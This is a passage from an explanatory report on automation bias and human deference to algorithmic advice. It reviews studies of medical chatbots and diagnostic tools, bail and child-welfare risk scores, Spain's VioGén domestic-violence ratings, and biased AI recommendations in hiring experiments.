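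They also trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but someone whose trust falls from six to five may still accept a recommendation. A hospital that only asked its staff how much they trusted each piece of advice might conclude that they could spot the bad advice, even though they would follow half of it. Participants learned after every decision whether the recommendation had been right, yet their trust fell by only about half a point over the whole session.

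The study counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the true acceptance rates may be slightly higher. Participants never gave their own diagnoses, so the 50% can't be converted into a hold rate. Some may have accepted wrong advice because they had no better idea.

Clinical experience appeared to matter in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), in which Leroy, Lee and colleagues tested a diagnostic tool. The tool, which is not a chatbot, underlines sentences in a child's records that match the criteria for autism, then suggests whether the child has it. Twenty-one clinicians each judged four real cases, two with the tool and two without. They were right in 66.7% of decisions without the tool, 62.5% when its suggestion was right and 40% when its suggestion was wrong.

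Clinicians still in training were right 69% of the time when the tool was right and never when it was wrong. For those who had finished training, the figures were 56% and 67%. However, the tool was wrong in only ten decisions, four by trainees and six by the others, so one different answer would have moved clinicians' overall accuracy when the tool was wrong from 40% to 30% or 50%. It would be surprising if trained clinicians really did better with wrong advice than with right advice, which is another sign that chance strongly influenced these numbers.

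### Where conversations with the public fail

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well chatbots help people decide what care to seek. In 2024 they asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical situations. Three doctors had written the situations and agreed on the best of five actions for each, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain each situation.

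The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants then named the conditions they had considered and chose an action.

People with a chatbot chose the right action no more often than the control group. Across both groups, participants chose it 43% of the time. The control group was better at naming a relevant condition, with odds of success 1.76 times as high as those of chatbot users. This suggests that the control group named one a little under half the time, and chatbot users about a third of the time.

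The chatbots had the necessary knowledge. The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the chatbot's answer, given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less |

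On average, the success rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the full description and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer. The larger drop therefore came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

The first loss occurred partly because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in answer to a question. In the other nine, the participant never gave the rest.

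A missing detail can reverse a chatbot's advice. Two participants described the same bleed around the brain in similar words, but GPT-4o told the first to rest in a dark room and the second to go to an emergency department. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that the second participant had described the headache as sudden and the worst ever. A doctor would have asked about this, but a patient may not know that it matters.

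The chatbots also made mistakes. Some built their answer around a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In two conversations, the chatbot gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. One chatbot recommended calling a partial American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

Participants had trouble using even good answers, because the chatbots usually mixed the relevant condition with irrelevant ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant, compared with 38.7% of the conditions participants listed in their final answers. Participants were therefore barely better than chance at choosing from the suggestions. Some had asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which probably limited what the chatbot suggested. Two justified their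 choices by treating the chatbot like a person, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident".

The participants earned £2.25 and had no real symptoms. A person in pain might describe it more fully and read the reply more carefully, or might be too frightened to do either. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the participants did, and their scores did not predict which situations people would find hard. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore badly overestimate how much it would help the public.

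### Newer models

The chatbots in this trial date from 2024, and later ones have more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues expected this improvement but were unsure whether it would help real users. Tests from 2026 suggest that the chatbots' side of the conversation still causes problems.

*Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes NOHARM, a test covering 100 clinical cases. The share of answers that could cause severe harm ranged from 8.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. These figures measure potential harm in the answers and don't account for what a user might leave out, misunderstand or ignore.

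Many models also fail to ask for the information they need. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), which tests consultations based on health records, most models often failed to ask about past illnesses, with failure rates of 95% for DeepSeek-V3 and 62% for HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for medicine. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) analysed why GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini reached wrong diagnoses in simulated consultations. In 40% of the failures, the model kept hedging or recommending general tests although it already had enough information. In another 30%, it never asked the few questions that would have settled the diagnosis. Stronger models failed less often but in similar ways.

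*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether models detect missing information by cutting off the second half of the user's last message. In one example, a request about mild postpartum depression stopped mid-sentence, and GPT-5.5 responded with a detailed three-month plan without mentioning that anything was missing. Anthropic's Opus model made no serious error of this kind in 50 trials, so not all chatbots have this problem.

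A reply can also contain sound advice and still leave the reader unsure what to do. In one example from *CARE-Bench*, a reply to someone who felt dizzy recommended self-care, listed signs that would call for urgent treatment and asked for more information. A doctor could work out which part applied, but a patient might stay at home because of the first part or go to hospital because of the second.

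These weaknesses could make advice less fair even if a chatbot responds equally well to every clear description. In *MedRoundsQA*, all the common failures became more frequent when simulated patients with low literacy described their symptoms vaguely or misleadingly. People who struggle to describe their symptoms may therefore get the worst advice, and some of them will also have trouble getting to a doctor.

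### Whether a patient should defer

A doctor who reads a chatbot's diagnosis can compare it with their own, question or examine the patient further, or order a test. Much of a doctor's diagnostic skill lies in knowing what to ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the one they finally accepted.

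Patients can do little of this. They can ask the chatbot again or search the internet, but they may not know which of two conflicting answers to believe. One participant in Bean's trial used a cleverer check, holding back a symptom to see whether the suggested condition would account for it, but the missing symptom might be the one that would have changed the advice.

Someone who can't tell good advice from bad may still do best by deferring to a good model, for the same reason that deferring helped the novice in the worked example. Given the full description, GPT-4o chose the right action 64.7% of the time, about 22 points more often than the participants did. A participant who had pasted the full description into GPT-4o and copied its answer would probably have done much better. With Llama 3, which was right 48.8% of the time, the gain would have been only about six points.

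Real patients have no full description of their case to paste into a chatbot. They can sensibly defer to its diagnosis only if it has the relevant information, so supplying that information is a better use of their effort than judging the diagnosis. Patients know better than any doctor when the pain began and what they have already taken. They can give these details without being asked, check that the reply reflects them, and ask which single action to take now.

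The risk of following a chatbot's advice also depends on what it recommends. Participants in Bean's trial tended to underestimate how urgent their situation was, with or without a chatbot, so a patient inclined to ignore advice to go to hospital may be making the same mistake. Following that advice usually leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary visit, whereas following advice to stay at home can be far more harmful if the chatbot has missed something. But chatbots can't send everyone to hospital, because unnecessary visits take up time that other patients need.

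Some evidence from real patients is more encouraging. In 2 Minute Medicine, Xi (2026) summarizes a study by Cotte and colleagues of an AI symptom checker. After using it, patients were less uncertain and made more appropriate use of health services.

A chatbot could also question patients before they see a doctor, who can then check its findings. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports a first clinical study of such a system. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, although they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. Even if a serious error occurred in one conversation in 50, a study of 98 patients would have about a 14% chance of including none.

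## Risk scores in courts, child protection and policing

Judges who set bail, social workers who screen reports of child abuse and police officers who protect threatened women must all predict what someone will do. A risk score estimates how likely a bad outcome is, such as a new crime or another assault, usually from official records or a questionnaire. The officials who use these scores have wide discretion and heavy caseloads, and a bail decision often takes only minutes. They also get little feedback on their mistakes. A judge may hear about a defendant who committed a crime after release, but not about one who was jailed and would have caused no trouble if released.

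### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers have the same difficulty. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and police rearrest 100 of them before trial. The other 300 are in jail, so the records can't show how many of them would have offended if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Studying only the released defendants doesn't solve it, because judges detain the people who worry them most.

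A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoids part of the problem. Over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, judges there saw a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for only some defendants. The PSA uses age and eight facts about criminal history to rate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge got the score. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest.

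Suppose each group of 1,000 defendants includes about 750 who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. Nobody knows that number, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. If judges without the score release 600 of these people and judges with it release 620, the score has prevented 20 unnecessary bail decisions, whatever the true total is. The trial can therefore show whether the score changed the number of mistakes, but not how many mistakes judges made in total.

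Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this reasoning to 1,891 first arrests from the trial.

| Share of cases | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Score recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge and score agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges who saw the score agreed with it somewhat more often, but they imposed cash bail at the same rate and were no more accurate. They still rejected 162 recommendations for cash bail and 70 for release.

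Following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, most clearly for non-white defendants. The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, so the researchers could only calculate the best and worst results it might have produced. Even so, the score alone would have made more mistakes than the judges about missed court dates and violent crime. The researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, which was also too harsh.

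Whether the judges did better overall depends on how bad an unnecessary bail order is compared with a wrongful release. For missed court dates, the evidence clearly favours the judges only if an unnecessary order is at least 1.63 times as bad. For violent crime, it favours them even if an unnecessary order is only 0.35 times as bad.

These interim results come from about 40% of the trial's cases and may also depend on who the judges were. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to the score more or less readily, and tests how this changes the estimated effect.

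### The same score with harsher judges

In Utah, the same score was more lenient than the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomised trial of 9,855 cases, in which Utah judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. When the score recommended release, judges who didn't see it imposed cash bail about 80% of the time, compared with about 72% for judges who did. Across all cases, showing judges the score reduced the use of cash bail from about 82% to 76%.

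When judges overrode the tool's recommendation, they usually spared the defendant cash bail in Dane County and imposed it in Utah. The risk ratings come from the same national formula, but each place sets its own rules for turning them into recommendations, and its judges have their own habits. The number of overrides doesn't show whether judges are being more lenient than the tool or harsher.

Imai and colleagues also object to treating a high risk as a reason to intervene. Two defendants may each have a 30% chance of committing a new crime if released without cash bail. Cash bail might prevent the crime in one case and make no difference in the other, and for some people it might make a crime more likely. A standard risk score gives both defendants the same number because it predicts only what happens without cash bail. A judge who treats them differently overrides the score but may be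 making the better decision.

To compare the effects of cash bail and release, the researchers must estimate what would have happened if the judges had decided differently. They rely on having almost everything the judges saw, including the police accounts. If two defendants look the same on paper and only one gets cash bail, the released defendant's outcome is a reasonable guide to what would have happened if the other had been released too. This works only if nothing outside the files influenced the judges, which is more believable in Utah than in a courtroom where defendants and lawyers speak.

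### The judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared individual judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with the local risk algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Matching the release rates separates a judge's ability to predict these outcomes from their willingness to risk them.

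The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and no one could observe what those people would have done if released. The researchers estimated this using lenient judges, who released nearly everyone with a low score. The city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the lenient judges' defendants resembled everyone else's. Without this method, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

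The study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar observable characteristics. They also had similar years of experience, so a court couldn't identify its best judges by seniority. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. After a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release,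 the weaker judges detained more low-risk people, although that arrest was almost no use in predicting what those people would do.

This finding can be consistent with the Dane County trial, where judges made fewer mistakes than the score. The trial tested the score's actual recommendations, including how often it recommended cash bail, whereas Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and tested only how well the algorithm ranked people. A score can rank defendants better than most judges do and still recommend bail for too many of them. Changing the threshold for bail would fix that without requiring judges to make better predictions.

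### Blame and mercy

Judges also have reasons to follow or reject a score that are unrelated to prediction. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky, where judges could already see each defendant's risk level. In June 2011, a new policy also recommended against requiring money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for those defendants. High-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation, served as a comparison.

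Albright estimates that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the policy required it, though part of the rise could have come from judges who had ignored them until then. Albright also estimates that the recommendations alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cutoff. In minor cases with no risk factors, where judges could already see everything the score reflected, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

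Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge, because some of the blame falls on whoever designed the policy if a released defendant commits a crime. This resembles the shared responsibility that psychologists propose as a cause of automation bias, but a judge who follows a recommendation to avoid blame may still have examined the case carefully. Albright's study measures bail decisions, which exist for every case, including those that end in detention. It therefore avoids the problem of unseen outcomes, but it can't show whether the extra leniency was wise.

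The change may also have affected defendants less than it appears. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that Kentucky's reform had little or no effect on incarceration. Both findings can be true if many of the people spared money bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

Pressure from voters can instead push judges to follow recommendations to detain. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing a competitive election followed such recommendations for high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and missed court dates and new arrests changed little. Accountability reduces automation bias in some experiments, but voters can hold judges accountable only for the mistakes they see, which don't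 include unnecessary detentions.

Judges in Virginia have rejected a risk score because they disagree with its purpose. The state's courts began using the score in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff for an alternative to prison. Those who narrowly qualified were six percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were 23% shorter. Yet judges imposed the alternative on fewer than half of all the offenders who qualified.

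The researchers compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after courts adopted the score, to see whether it reduced crime. This comparison measures the effect on everyone sentenced, so it doesn't require knowing what each imprisoned person would have done if free. Longer sentences for high-risk offenders cancelled out shorter ones for low-risk offenders, so incarceration didn't fall. The researchers also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the score less over time.

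One reason was age. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they got higher scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for mercy. The score increased young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points compared with older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. In the version Stevenson and Doleac published in 2024, following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. A judge who rejects that trade-off may still be predicting reoffending accurately.

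### When leniency goes to white defendants

Virginia's risk score didn't detectably change racial disparities statewide, but they grew in the courts that responded to it most. Black defendants had higher scores on average. Judges also used their discretion unevenly and were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

In an earlier version of the Kentucky paper, from 2024, Albright also reported that the lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, summarise two causes from a still earlier version. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

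A racial gap in overrides could reflect selective adherence only if it appears within individual judges' caseloads. Differences between counties can produce a gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose judges follow lenient advice 80% of the time in one county and 50% in another. If 80% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants are in the more compliant county, white defendants benefit from the advice 74% of the time and Black defendants 56%. Getting judges in the second county to follow the advice as often as those in the first would close that gap, but training individual judges not to discriminate wouldn't.

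### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, social workers answer calls about possible child abuse and neglect and decide whether to investigate, which the county calls screening a case in. Since August 2016, a tool has helped them by searching hundreds of items in public records and scoring most calls from 1 to 20. It predicts whether the county will place a child outside the home and whether someone will call about the child again. If the placement score is 18 or higher, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory," although a supervisor can still approve closing the case.

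For a time, a fault gave the tool wrong information, often a zero where a family had a history, so some of the scores it showed were too low and others too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate.

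Workers did take the tool's scores into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but afterwards they chose more high-scoring cases and fewer low-scoring ones. They also caught many of its mistakes. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. When investigators visited, they offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, and to 15% of the rest.

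Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those marked that way by mistake. Some of those mistakenly marked calls may have deserved investigation anyway.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the call and open the original records, where the missing history was still visible. These workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score may be less practised at reading the records. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine also had contrary information, but they had far less time to examine it.

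The evidence is limited because most of the errors were small, and a score counted as wrong only if it differed from the recalculated one, which could also be mistaken about the child. For calls where investigation should have been mandatory, workers investigated at about the same rate however low the displayed score was. Yet that rate had risen from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. The displayed score may therefore not explain the whole rise, and workers may also have started reading the records more carefully.

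Unseen outcomes are a problem here too. When workers close a case without a visit, the county usually learns that a child was in danger only if someone calls again. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore check decisions to investigate against what happened next, but not decisions to close a case.

### Whether the workers made the tool fairer

The tool's introduction led workers to screen in a slightly smaller share of Black children and a slightly larger share of white children. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with the tool's rather than with the workers' own earlier ones. They calculated that the tool alone would have produced a screen-in rate 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to nine points.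 In interviews, workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and allowed for information that wasn't available to the tool.

The Associated Press reported in April 2022 that the county called this research hypothetical, because the tool never decides alone. The researchers repeated the analysis with updated data from the county and found that the tool alone would still have produced the larger gap. The county's objection accurately describes its practice, but the comparison is useful for judging what would happen if workers deferred to the tool more.

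A smaller gap doesn't by itself show good judgment. The Associated Press also reported that workers disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. Reversing a random third of its decisions, in both directions, would have shrunk a 20-point gap to about seven points, because random decisions treat everyone alike. Workers would also have closed many dangerous cases and investigated many harmless ones. Better evidence of their judgment is that they often overrode the scores that the fault had made wrong.

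People also disagree about what the tool should predict. It is trained on records of public services, which poorer families use more, and one of the outcomes it predicts is the county's own decision to remove a child. If the county has treated Black families more harshly, a score that accurately predicts its decisions may repeat that treatment. But if a family's higher score reflects greater danger, overriding it to narrow the racial gap could leave a child unprotected. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) cites research in which affected communities worried that such tools would perpetuate bias and influence workers for the worse.

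### Spain's domestic-violence score

VioGén, which Spain's interior ministry introduced in 2007, rates the risk that a violent partner or former partner will attack a woman again. Police ask the woman questions and enter her answers (Spain in English, *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence*, 2025). The software's rating determines how much protection she gets. By January 2025 police had made more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, *Instrucción 1/2025*, 2025).

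Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit with a foundation for survivors, reports that officers left the rating unchanged 95% of the time and concludes that they treat it as more than a recommendation. However, the figure comes from a 2014 study and measures only agreement. Officers could raise a rating but not lower it, so the 95% includes any cases where they thought it was too high. Officers also enter the answers the rating is based on, and one who is worried about a woman may record them in a way that produces a higher rating.

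Still, 95% is far above the agreement rates in Dane County and Allegheny County, and Eticas cites research suggesting that officers question the score less when they are busy. Raising a rating also creates work for colleagues, and officers who accept the rating have an official reason for doing so. These pressures could produce the same figure even if officers don't blindly trust the software.

Eticas had been asking the ministry for information since 2018 and had offered a free internal audit, which never took place, so it worked from public data and the experiences of women and their lawyers. It found that the women affected had little say in VioGén and that most studies of the system came from people who had helped develop it or had links to the ministry or the police. Martínez, García and colleagues, in *Policía predictiva*, cite one such study, which found that VioGén reduced repeat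 violence, but note that outsiders lack the data to check for discrimination.

In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported on women whose partners had killed them after VioGén rated them at little risk. It cited a judicial review of 98 killings in which 55 of the women had a low or negligible rating. More recently, Madrid's regional government said that three of the last four women allegedly killed there by partners or former partners since October 2025 had low ratings. It has asked for a thorough review of the questionnaires.

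These alarming figures don't show that the ratings are useless. In the judicial review, 56% of the killings were of women with low or negligible ratings. If 85% of all rated women were in that group, a woman with a higher rating would be about four and a half times as likely to be killed. Most of the deaths would still be in the low group because it is so much larger. Women with high ratings also get more protection, and if it saves some of them, the score will look less accurate than it was.

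The ministry's new protocol, VioGén-2, took effect on 30 June 2025. It alerts judges and prosecutors to cases that could turn deadly, and sets out special procedures for persistent attackers and for women whom police have trouble protecting. It also requires training in data protection. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the ministry removed the "no risk detected" level. Four levels remain, from low to extreme, and *Datos estadísticos* (2026), the system's monthly bulletin, states that each carries mandatory protection measures. In April 2026, Ground News' *The new VioGén-2 system will improve risk assessment in gender-based violence* (2026) described a public contract to review the risk questionnaires.

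Removing the lowest risk level is a sensible response to automation bias, even if officers never become more sceptical. If the software wrongly rates a woman as low-risk, she now gets some protection, so her safety depends less on an officer noticing the mistake.

### Do officials trust machines more than people?

Officials in these studies range from Utah judges who rejected most recommendations for release to Spanish officers who almost never changed the tool's assessment. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task matters. Research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, such as identifying an engine fault, which have a right answer. In predictions about people, where even the best tool is often wrong, researchers have more often found that users reject advice after seeing it fail.

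Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested officials in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people made decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction about each teacher along with other information that could contradict it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

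| Participants | More deference to the algorithm than to the expert? | Selective adherence? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | No | Not tested |
| 904 citizens | No | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

These results, like those from Skitka's written scenarios, count against the idea that people defer to a computer because it is a computer. But the experiments don't rule out automation bias among officials, as this literature usually defines it. If people deferred too much to the algorithm and the expert equally, the comparison would show no difference. Participants also had the contrary evidence on the page, whereas a busy officer may never look for it.

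The citizens in the second experiment followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert, but the civil servants did not. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. The scandal may have made them unusually careful, but their training may also protect them, or people may behave better when they know researchers are watching. The records from Kentucky and Virginia are more worrying because those judges were deciding real cases, although they may have had information about the defendants that the researchers lacked.

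### When overrides make decisions fairer

An override can correct a score's unfairness if the official knows something relevant that the score leaves out or gets wrong. Suppose 25% of the people in each of two groups need an intervention. A score flags all of them, but it also wrongly flags another 5% of group A and 15% of group B.

| What officials do | Intervention in group A | Intervention in group B | Gap |
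|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every flag | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Cancel half of all flags at random | 15% | 20% | 5 points |
| Cancel two-thirds of the wrong flags | 26.7% | 30% | 3.3 points |
| Cancel 60% of flags in A and 40% in B, without regard to need | 12% | 24% | 12 points |

Cancelling half of the flags at random halves the gap but denies the intervention to half of the people who need it. Officials who can recognise wrong flags reduce the gap further and miss nobody. The Allegheny workers had some of this ability because they could check the original records. The best judges in the mid-Atlantic city had some of it too. When officials give one group the benefit of the doubt more often, as in Virginia's most responsive courts, discretion can make the gap wider than the score alone would.

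An agency that tried to prevent this by requiring staff to override scores equally often for both groups could block justified overrides. In the example, the officials who catch two-thirds of the wrong flags cancel 11% of all flags in group A and 25% in group B, because the score is wrong more often about group B. To distinguish such overrides from favouritism, the agency would have to check a sample of decisions, including some where staff followed the score, against the original files, with the person's group hidden where possible.

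## Hiring and grading

Many recruiters, lenders and teachers now see a software rating of a person before giving their own. Each decision seems minor compared with a jail term or a missed cancer, but a large employer makes thousands of them, and a tool that slightly favours one group can bias them all. The people who lose out rarely learn why. A rejected job applicant usually gets a standard letter, and the employer never learns how that person would have done in the job, just as a court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Pupils are better placed because they can see and dispute a mark, although they may not know that software suggested it.

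### Shortlists of equally good applicants

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people recruited online in the United States to shortlist applicants for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men. Two were white and two belonged to one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and these four were equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone paying attention would reject him and have to choose both men from one group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often white men made up the majority of the shortlist.

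Participants did the first job without AI. For the next three, they saw recommendations that the researchers had made up. One set was even-handed and recommended one man from each group. Another was severely biased and recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. The third was moderately biased, to a degree based on tests of three real language models. For both well-paid and poorly paid jobs, about three-quarters of the CVs that those models ranked highest belonged to white men. The researchers reversed the direction of the bias for some participants.

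| AI's recommendations | White majority chosen, well-paid jobs | White majority chosen, poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Even-handed | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately biased towards white men | 75% | 70% |
| Severely biased towards white men | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately biased towards other men | 25% | 23% |
| Severely biased towards other men | 9% | 14% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and reduced only the severe bias. They followed the AI about as closely when it favoured Black, Hispanic or Asian men as when it favoured white men, so the experiment shows little sign of selective adherence. The 90% figure refers to majorities, not to individual applicants' chances. Because every shortlist included at least one man from each group, under the severe bias a white applicant for a well-paid job had about a 95% chance of selection, and an applicant from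 another group had about a 55% chance.

The four applicants were equally good, so participants didn't choose worse ones by following the AI. Someone who can't separate equally good applicants may sensibly let a recommendation break the tie, so the experiment doesn't show that people would pass over a better applicant because of a tool's recommendation. Participants also had little chance of noticing the bias. An unbiased tool that picked two of the four men at random would pick two from the same group one time in three, so one such recommendation gives a recruiter no reason for alarm. If the tool recommended both white men for three jobs in a row, chance would be a poor explanation (about 1 in 216), but only someone who looked at the three jobs together would see the pattern.

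The AI influenced even people who doubted its advice. When the severely biased AI favoured non-white men for well-paid jobs, participants who called its advice poor still chose mostly white candidates about 45 percentage points less often than they did without AI. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, though this part of the analysis was exploratory.

Some participants took an implicit-association test before shortlisting. The test measures how quickly a person pairs racial groups with words for high or low status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking it first increased the preference for Black and Hispanic men in well-paid jobs by about 13% and reduced the preference for Asian men in poorly paid jobs by about 13%. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual differences was. That pattern concerns which men people preferred for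 which jobs, not how closely they followed the AI. The test may therefore weaken stereotypes a little, but these results are not good evidence that it helps people resist a biased tool.

### Professionals who made little use of the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals made 12 choices, each between two of these people, and earned more if the person they picked had done many sums or repaid a lot.

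About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how the AI had graded each characteristic, including being a woman or an Italian.

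The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice in favour of one's own judgment, rather than automation bias.

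Yet the generic AI changed whom professionals chose. They favoured women when working alone, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce nationality bias. Underreliance therefore doesn't protect applicants from a biased tool, because a small push in the same direction, repeated over hundreds of decisions, is enough to change which group is chosen more often.

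Some professionals may have knowingly accepted the discrimination. In the researchers' tests, the generic AI predicted performance better than the fair one (about 91% accuracy against 85%), and the professionals' pay depended on performance. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, people described their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer whose pay depends on the result the tool predicts has little reason to correct a bias that helps predict it. The interviewees also wanted to know whether their past decisions had turned out well and when they should override the AI.

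The paper reports that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences, and that their own preferences influenced their choices equally with and without AI. The tool's bias may add to the person's without amplifying it, which is a simpler explanation than selective adherence and fits both results. A manager who prefers men will agree more often with a tool that prefers men, even if the tool influences him no more than it influences anyone else.

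### Choosing not to see the reasons

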